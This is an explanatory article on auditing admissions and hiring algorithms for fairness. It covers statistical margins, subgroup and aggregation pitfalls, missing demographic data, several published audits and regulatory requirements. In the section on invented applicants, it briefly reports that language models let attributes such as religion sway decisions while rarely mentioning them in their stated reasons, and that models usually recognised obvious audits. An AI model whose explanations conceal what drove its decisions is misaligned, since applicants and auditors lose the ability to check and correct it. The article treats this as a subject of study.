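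5. **The estimate.** The auditor should calculate it on applicants whose files the program did not learn from, because programs usually look more accurate on their own training data.
6. **The uncertainty.** A gap between two groups can arise by chance, especially if the groups are small.

### How much of a gap could be chance

Suppose the auditor of the running example examines final decisions, compares A with B, trusts the label and tests equal opportunity. The common cut-off gives true positive rates of 70.7% and 54.8%, a gap of 15.9 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error for a gap between two rates is

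1.96 × √[*p*_A(1 − *p*_A)/*n*_A + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)/*n*_B]

Here *p* is each group's true positive rate and *n* is its number of qualified applicants. With 580 and 420 qualified applicants, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.707 × 0.293/580 + 0.548 × 0.452/420) = 0.060

The gap is therefore 15.9 points, plus or minus 6. Among this year's applicants it is exactly 15.9, because the college counted all of them. The margin of error applies to the gap among applicants of this kind in general, and it assumes that this year's applicants are a random sample of them.

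If the auditor had only a tenth of the applicants, with 58 and 42 qualified in the two groups, the same gap would have a margin of error of 19 points, and the interval would run from −3 to 35. The auditor couldn't rule out that the tool gave both groups the same chance, but couldn't conclude that it was fair either, because a gap of 30 points would be just as consistent with the data.

| Gap under the common cut-off | People counted, A / B | Size of gap | Margin, all applicants | Margin, a tenth of them |
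|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission rate | 1,000 / 1,000 | 20.0 | ±4.2 | ±13.3 |
| True positive rate | 580 / 420 | 15.9 | ±6.0 | ±19.1 |
| False positive rate | 420 / 580 | 9.4 | ±4.7 | ±15.0 |
| Precision | 500 / 300 | 5.3 | ±5.9 | ±18.5 |

Demographic parity is the easiest of these criteria to test because it is measured on every applicant. The gap in admission rates would still be clear with only 200 applicants, but the gap in precision could be due to chance even with all 2,000.

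These margins account only for chance. In the earlier example, where the label wrongly marked 84 of B's rejected applicants as unqualified, the gap almost disappeared. With the same labeling error, a larger sample would make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

### Small and overlapping groups

A tool can treat two groups equally on average and still treat part of one of them badly. Suppose half of the qualified applicants in each group are women, and the college's 640 correct admissions divide like this:

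| Qualified applicants admitted | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 230 of 290 (79%) | 90 of 210 (43%) | 320 of 500 (64%) |
| Men | 180 of 290 (62%) | 140 of 210 (67%) | 320 of 500 (64%) |
| All | 410 of 580 (71%) | 230 of 420 (55%) | 640 of 1,000 (64%) |

Auditors who compared applicants only by sex would find no gap. If they compared them only by group, they would find the 15.9-point gap and might conclude that everyone in B was at a disadvantage, although B's men do slightly better than A's. Only a comparison by both sex and group shows that B's women are the ones at a disadvantage, with chances 36 points lower than those of A's women.

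Auditors can't reliably test every combination of attributes. Five yes/no attributes make 32 groups, with an average of about 62 of the 2,000 applicants in each. Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. If a tool had no real gaps and an auditor made 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of finding at least one "significant" gap would be 64%. Requiring stronger evidence from each test reduces false alarms, but the auditor will miss more real gaps. It is usually better to choose in advance a few combinations that there is reason to worry about.

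### Missing records of group membership

Many applicants don't state their race, and some institutions don't ask. If the people who answer differ from those who don't, the missing answers can distort an audit. Suppose that 40% of A's applicants state their group, whether or not they get in. In B, 60% of admitted applicants and 31% of rejected ones do, perhaps because the college asks again at enrolment. The auditor would calculate admission rates of 50% for A and 45% for B, a ratio of 0.91, which is above four fifths. But B's true admission rate is 30%, so the true ratio is 0.6.

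An auditor can instead guess each applicant's group from a name or address, but wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make the gap look smaller. In the earlier example, where 80% of B's applicants and 20% of A's live in the south of the city, an auditor who treated all southerners as B and all northerners as A would find admission rates of 34% and 46%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

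### How combining jobs or programmes hides a gap

Suppose a college has an engineering programme and a nursing programme, each with 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. Engineering admits 300 from A and 200 from B, and nursing does the reverse. Each programme fails the four-fifths rule, but the college as a whole admits 500 people from each group. At Berkeley in 1973, by contrast, combining departments produced a gap that most departments didn't have.

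Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found hidden gaps of this kind in a widely used hiring tool made by pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the employer's current staff from other players, and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Pymetrics' own researchers had analyzed all the jobs together and found no racial gap large enough to fail the four-fifths rule.

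Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. When they combined the jobs, they too found ratios well above 0.8. They then tested each position separately, provided that at least 30 of its applicants had stated their race. To count as having adverse impact on a group, a position had to fail the four-fifths rule, and the gap also had to be statistically significant. For significance they used

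*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. A gap counts as significant if *z* is at least 1.96.

| | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all jobs combined | 58.3% | 56.8% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
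| Positions with adverse impact | 0.5% | 0.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

Bommasani and colleagues tested hundreds of positions, so they applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, 17.6% of positions would have counted as having adverse impact on Black applicants. The flagged positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The researchers' article for Stanford HAI, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, mistakenly gives the 26% as a share of applicants rather than applications.

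About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, which kept many people and positions out of the count. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that the true amount of adverse impact is larger. The number of people affected is probably higher, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race score differently from those who don't. The audit can also miss adverse impact in positions with few applicants. If a tool recommended 15 of 30 applicants from one group and 9 of 30 from another, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.6, but *z* would be only 1.6, too low to be statistically significant.

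The study is strong evidence that the earlier, combined audit missed real gaps in recommendation rates. It can't establish whether the tool rejected people who would have done the job well, because the records don't cover later job performance. It also didn't compare the tool with the decisions the same employers would have made without it, so it doesn't establish the Stanford HAI article's claim that such tools "increase racial bias".

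Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools under a 2021 law, but its guidance lets a vendor supply combined data from several employers and doesn't address how combined and separate results differ. A college that uses one tool for many programmes also has to choose whether to audit them together or separately.

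### Testing predictions about students

The most thorough audit of predictions for admissions comes from Denmark, where students apply to a particular programme and a central system ranks them to fill places. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) built several kinds of model to predict whether a student would complete the programme. They trained the models on 376,802 students who entered higher education between 2006 and 2016, and tested them on 47,404 who entered in 2017. The groups were men and women, students with and without an immigrant background, and students above and below the median for family income, wealth and education.

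| Criterion | What they compared across groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share predicted to graduate | Unequal for nearly every group and program |
| Equalised odds | True and false positive rates | Unequal for nearly every group and program |
| Calibration within groups | Graduation rates among students with similar scores | No significant gap |

The errors mostly disfavored historically disadvantaged groups, but they disfavored men relative to women. Based on the running example, we would expect this pattern when a reasonably calibrated score is applied to groups with different base rates.

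Nielsen and colleagues' tests made calibration easier to pass than the other criteria. They divided students into five score bins and required stronger evidence of a gap in each bin because they were running five tests, but they made no such adjustment for the other criteria. Only about 11% of the 2017 students had an immigrant background, an average of about 1,000 per bin, so a gap in graduation rates of less than about four percentage points could easily go undetected. "No significant gap" therefore means that any failure of calibration was probably small.

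Nielsen and colleagues also compared their programs with the existing rankings by school grades and by human assessors. They used ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, because rankings have no scores to calibrate. ABROCA is zero if a ranking separates graduates from non-graduates in exactly the same way in both groups. By this measure, most of the programs were about as fair as the existing rankings, and one was fairer.

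ABROCA doesn't depend on where the cut-off is, which Nielsen and colleagues count as an advantage. But it can miss the inequality that applicants would notice. In the running example, ABROCA is only about 0.015 because the curves for A and B lie close together. Yet the common cut-off gives A's qualified applicants a chance of admission 15.9 percentage points higher than B's.

Nielsen and colleagues avoided the problem of selective labels by studying only students already admitted, since college records show whether they graduated. Danish universities were about to cut their intake by 10%, so the researchers examined which of these students each method would have turned away. Even the simplest program would have kept 377 more eventual graduates than the existing rankings when rejecting 4,025 students. The study doesn't show how accurate the programs would be for applicants the universities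 had rejected.

Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, carried out a similar audit using national American data on students who were in 10th grade in 2002 and later attended four-year colleges. Their programs used 27 facts about the students and their schools to predict who would have a bachelor's degree eight years after the expected end of high school, and were right about 77% of the time. The table shows results for one of the four kinds of program they tested. Its last row can be calculated from the other three using the formula for precision.

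| | Asian | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who earned a degree | 73% | 72% | 56% | 63% |
| Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | 6% | 12% | 19% | 21% |
| Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed | 73% | 65% | 33% | 28% |
| Precision | 78% | 77% | 76% | 83% |

Gándara and colleagues conclude that the programs were biased against Black and Hispanic students. The last row suggests that the cases of these two groups differ. Predictions of success were about equally reliable for Black and white students, and because their base rates were so different, the error rates had to differ. Among students predicted to succeed, Hispanic students did so more often than white students. The program also wrongly predicted failure for a larger share of Hispanic graduates than of white graduates. Both figures suggest that the program was harder on Hispanic students, though differences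 in how the groups' scores were spread could explain part of this.

The results for smaller groups varied much more across random splits of the data than those for larger groups. The researchers also merged Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into one "unprivileged" group, which hid the differences between them.

Gándara and colleagues also tried four ways of reducing the gaps, and none removed them. They didn't try separate cut-offs for each group, arguing that adjustments after training often work worse and are controversial in education. But in a much larger comparison, Cruz and Hardt found that group cut-offs matched or beat the alternatives, so the failure of these four methods doesn't show that the gaps couldn't be closed. One of the four supposedly improved fairness and also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. A fairness constraint would not normally do that, so the result needs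 checking before anyone relies on it.

A less reliable audit comes from the University of Dubai. *LLM-Augmented and Fair Machine Learning Framework for University Admission Prediction* (Abbadi, Himeur and colleagues, 2025) reported predicted admission rates of 67% for men and 76% for women, and of 67% for students whose parents had less education and 78% for those whose parents had more. These figures don't describe admissions to the university. The researchers merged four datasets with about 2,350 records in all, and prepared one of them, on the test results of 1,000 high school students, for the fairness audit. Performance in that dataset was the average of mathematics, reading and writing scores.

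The study gives no margin of error for the 9-point gap between men and women. If the rates come from all 1,000 students, half of them women, the margin is about 6 points and the gap is probably real within that dataset. If they come only from the fifth of the data the researchers held back for testing, the margin is about 12 points and the gap could be due to chance.

Abbadi and colleagues also removed 39 of the 400 records in another dataset because the outcomes looked wrong, such as strong applicants marked as rejected. Their best program's accuracy then rose from 86.5% to 91%. Some of those records may have been errors, but an auditor checking for discrimination would also look for strong applicants who were turned away. Deleting their records makes a program look more accurate and could remove evidence of unfairness.

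### Inventing applicants to test language models

Researchers can test a language model without any college's records by inventing applicants and asking the model whether to admit them. They can then compare applicants who differ in only one respect, which is rare among real applicants.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, created 30,000 fictional applicants whose grades, test scores, activities and family circumstances were related roughly as they are among real applicants. They had four small, now old models (Qwen 2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) each act as an admissions committee member at 60 American colleges. The models made about five million decisions in total.

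The models favoured poorer applicants and those whose parents had not been to college. Among applicants with similar academic records, those with a fee waiver had odds of admission 1.86 to 5.87 times as high as those without, depending on the model. This would raise a 20% chance of admission to between 32% and 59%. Academic performance still mattered a great deal, since moving up one fifth of the applicant pool multiplied the odds by 2.45 to 3.83.

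How the researchers asked the question also changed the results. Llama rejected almost everyone when it had to answer with one word, but admitted plausible numbers of applicants when it had to give reasons. Across the models, the reasons often included hardship, yet the advantage from a fee waiver generally shrank. The invented files contained no essays or recommendation letters, so the study is better evidence that a model can apply a preference nobody requested than of what would happen at a real college.

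*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, on invented applicants for jobs, loans and university places. There were 1,500 university applicants. The researchers had a language model read a few applications and suggest attributes that might affect a decision, rather than choosing the attributes themselves in advance. For each suggested attribute, they produced two versions of every application, one with the attribute and one without.

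This design can detect small effects because each applicant serves as their own comparison. If 150 of 1,500 applicants get in only with the attribute and 100 get in only without it, the attribute raises the admission rate by 3.3 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Comparing two separate sets of 1,500 applicants with admission rates near 50% would give a margin of 3.6 points, which is too wide to rule out chance.

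Arcuschin and colleagues looked for attributes that changed a model's decisions but seldom appeared in its stated reasons. In the hiring task, several models favoured women or applicants with names common among Black Americans by about three to five points. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but mentioned religion in only 12% of the responses where religion had changed the decision. Across the tasks, they also found effects from attributes that nobody had thought to test, such as the formality of an applicant's writing. A college that checks only a model's explanations could therefore miss attributes that affect its decisions.

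Other researchers doubt that such tests measure much about the models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. The models almost always recognised an obvious audit, and being listed first helped a candidate as much as belonging to any group did. These findings conflict with Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring results, but the two studies used different prompts and methods. Neither result necessarily holds for a particular college's prompt and application form.

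Repeating a test helps to measure how stable the answers are. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2, act as school counsellors and give advice about invented pupils. In five runs with one model, DeepSeek Chat, the answers had a correlation of 0.89, which is high, but an individual could still get a different answer in another run. Updates can also change a model's answers. According to *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research on student selection found that bias could change in size and even direction between versions of a model. An audit of one version is therefore weak evidence about bias in a later one.

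### What colleges with such tools have published

Virginia Tech has AI score essays alongside a human reader and leaves final decisions to trained staff. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill uses AI to produce information about applicants' essays and school transcripts, and says trained people evaluate every application. Neither university appears to have published its AI system's scores by race, sex or family income. Without those scores, outsiders can't tell whether the AI and the human readers disagree more often about some groups than others, or which groups the disagreements favour.

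At one unnamed selective university, admissions officers see a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee and colleagues tested whether arbitrary differences in that score affected decisions. They trained two programs in the same way, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The programs were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions round. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which program's score the officers would see.

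Among the applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (95% interval about −0.2 to 1.1), which could easily be due to chance. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of one point would be a quarter of their chance of admission. The experiment rules out that admissions decisions simply follow the score, but not that the score has a modest influence.

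The experiment also can't show why the officers were so little affected. They may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have relied on them while ignoring small differences. The second explanation would be less reassuring if both programs shared a bias, because the experiment varied only the part of the score on which the programs disagreed.

Lee and colleagues published results by group:

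| Group | Average score, first / second program | Effect of showing the higher score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Under-represented minorities | 7.4 / 7.9 | +1.6 (±2.4) |
| Other applicants | 5.2 / 5.1 | +0.3 (±0.7) |
| Women | 6.7 / 6.7 | 0.0 (±1.4) |
| Men | 4.9 / 4.9 | +0.6 (±0.7) |
| Parents had not been to college | 5.7 / 6.2 | +0.5 (±1.7) |
| A parent had been to college | 5.4 / 5.3 | +0.4 (±0.7) |

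None of the effects is statistically significant. But for under-represented minorities, the data are consistent with anything from a small negative effect to an increase of four points, because only 1,740 of them had two different scores. The paper doesn't report whether applicants with the same score were equally likely to be admitted regardless of group. Even that comparison would use past admission decisions as the label, so it couldn't show whether the score identified the applicants who would have done well.

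### What authorities ask for

In its September 2026 letter, the House Committee on Education and Workforce also asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, how well colleges detect applicants' own use of AI and how they check that the outputs of AI in admissions and scholarship awards "are accurate and treat applicants impartially". The letter doesn't define impartial treatment. A college could answer that its tool ignores race, that it gives qualified applicants from every group the same chance, or that its scores mean the same for everyone, and a tool could meet one of these standards but not another.

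A separate federal effort implies a more definite criterion, conditional demographic parity. In August 2025, the Trump administration announced that the Education Department would collect admissions data by race and sex, along with applicants' test scores and grades. Comparing admission rates across groups among applicants with similar scores tests for this criterion. In the running example, the common cut-off passes this test, but the cut-offs for equal opportunity fail it.

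The test works well only if the score ranges are narrow. Suppose the college reported its top three bands as one. The combined band would show that it admitted 500 of A's 700 applicants (71%) and 300 of B's 500 (60%). The college would appear to prefer A, although the gap arises only because a larger share of A's applicants are near the top of the range. Colleges also consider more than scores and grades, such as essays and intended major. A gap in these data is a reason to look at the files, but it can't by itself prove that a college used race.

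The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that decide admissions as high-risk. Nielsen and colleagues list the main duties for such systems, which cover risk management, data quality, documentation and record-keeping, information for the institutions that use the system, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of these duties requires a college to meet a particular fairness criterion. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

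Nielsen and colleagues think a simple program could meet the requirements, because people can see how each grade affects its predictions. They are less sure about the most accurate program in their study, which even specialists can explain only approximately. Human oversight is also difficult in admissions, because when an officer overrules the program to admit one applicant, someone else loses a place. The officer has to judge both files to know whether the change was an improvement. Nielsen and colleagues assumed that officers would overrule about 18% of decisions and that their choices would turn out no better than the existing rankings. On that assumption, oversight would cost the Danish government about $15.6 million a year in lost revenue, out of an expected gain of $86 million. The cost would be lower if officers overruled the program mainly when it was wrong, but the study had no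 data on whether they would.
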